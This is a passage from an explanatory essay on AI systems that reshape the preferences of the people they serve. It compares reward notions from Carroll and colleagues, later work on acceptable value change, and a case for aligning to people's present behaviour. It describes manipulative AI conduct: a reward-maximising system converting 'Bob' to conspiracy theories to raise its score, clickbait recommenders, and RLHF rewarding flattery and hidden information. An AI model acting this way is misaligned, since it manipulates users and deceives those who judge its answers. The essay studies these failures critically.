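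| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not change how their values develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The system chooses clickbait and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen set of values | Someone must choose the values, and the system may still lead people away from them |
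| ParetoUD | Every version of the person must do at least as well as without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward, so it has the same problem. ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, considers only plans that no version of the person would think worse than having no AI. From these, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, even one conspiracy theory makes the original Bob worse off, so the system must do nothing.

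Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon prevents strategies that take many steps to increase reward, but the system may need a longer one to detect that clickbait eventually drives users away. Carroll and colleagues also analyse a simple class of cases with two versions of a person. They prove that a system maximising real-time reward will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person can be satisfied better on average.

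They argue that existing methods already resemble some of these notions. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is close to real-time reward. RLHF for language models is close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, which rewards flattery and hiding information. The comparisons are simplified, and the toy examples show that each notion can fail but not how often it would in practice. The inaction baseline is also hard to define for someone who has relied on an assistant since childhood. But the dilemma arises even though the model assumes that the system knows every version of a person's preferences perfectly, so better value learning alone can't remove it.

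Later work has mostly tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable change. *Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad, and considers whether people endorse how their values developed. Endorsing only the resulting values would not be enough, because Bob is satisfied after his conversion but might object if he learned that the system converted him to raise its score. Tomašev and colleagues' adaptive assistants similarly need some indication of which new values suit their users.

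*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people whose moral preferences changed over time and found that the reasons for the change differed. Later answers are the better target when someone is working out what they think by making decisions, but earlier answers may be better when someone has stopped considering all the information. The answers alone don't show which of these happened, so a system that always follows the latest answer will sometimes replace a considered view with a careless one.

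### The case for keeping present behaviour

Every alternative requires someone to decide what counts as improvement. Designers would choose how to simulate reflection, which historical records to learn from, where one community ends and another begins, or which needs count as basic. They could be confident in these choices and still be wrong. In the 1920s, many educated reformers regarded eugenics as moral progress, and a system built on their idea of where morality was heading could have entrenched eugenics. Leibo and colleagues warn that pursuing a single correct vision can become coercive, because it treats people who disagree as mistaken.

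Present behaviour at least comes from the people the system will affect. If an assistant gets a villager's wishes wrong, she can say so and point to what she did last week. She has no comparable way to challenge a claim about what she would want after a thousand years of reflection. Targets that people can check and contest give them some control over powerful systems, and some reason to accept decisions they dislike.

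Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for caution between people. He argues that if a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, you should accept that, because people are bad at predicting what others would come to want and too inclined to interfere for others' own good. The essay doesn't apply the same limit to a superintelligent AI, which might predict people far better than we can. But a developer today has no such AI and no proven way to verify the predictions one would make, so the advice about friends seems to fit the developer's situation better.

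A developer who relies on present behaviour is still not neutral. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an argument by Baum and Slavkovik that combining people's preferences may only move the moral choices elsewhere. The developer has to decide whose behaviour to record, how much each person counts, and what to do when people's preferences conflict. Children and future generations have little or no say, though they may live with the results longest.

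The argument from consent gives great weight to people's present objections, so it supports letting them refuse or reverse what a system does. It doesn't follow that a system should pursue whatever it infers from their choices, since people may have made those choices under pressure or without knowing how a system would use them. If the villagers, including the deckhands, vote in secret to keep their Fridays free, they have consented to a scheduler that respects the custom, but a harbour log showing idle Fridays doesn't establish that consent.
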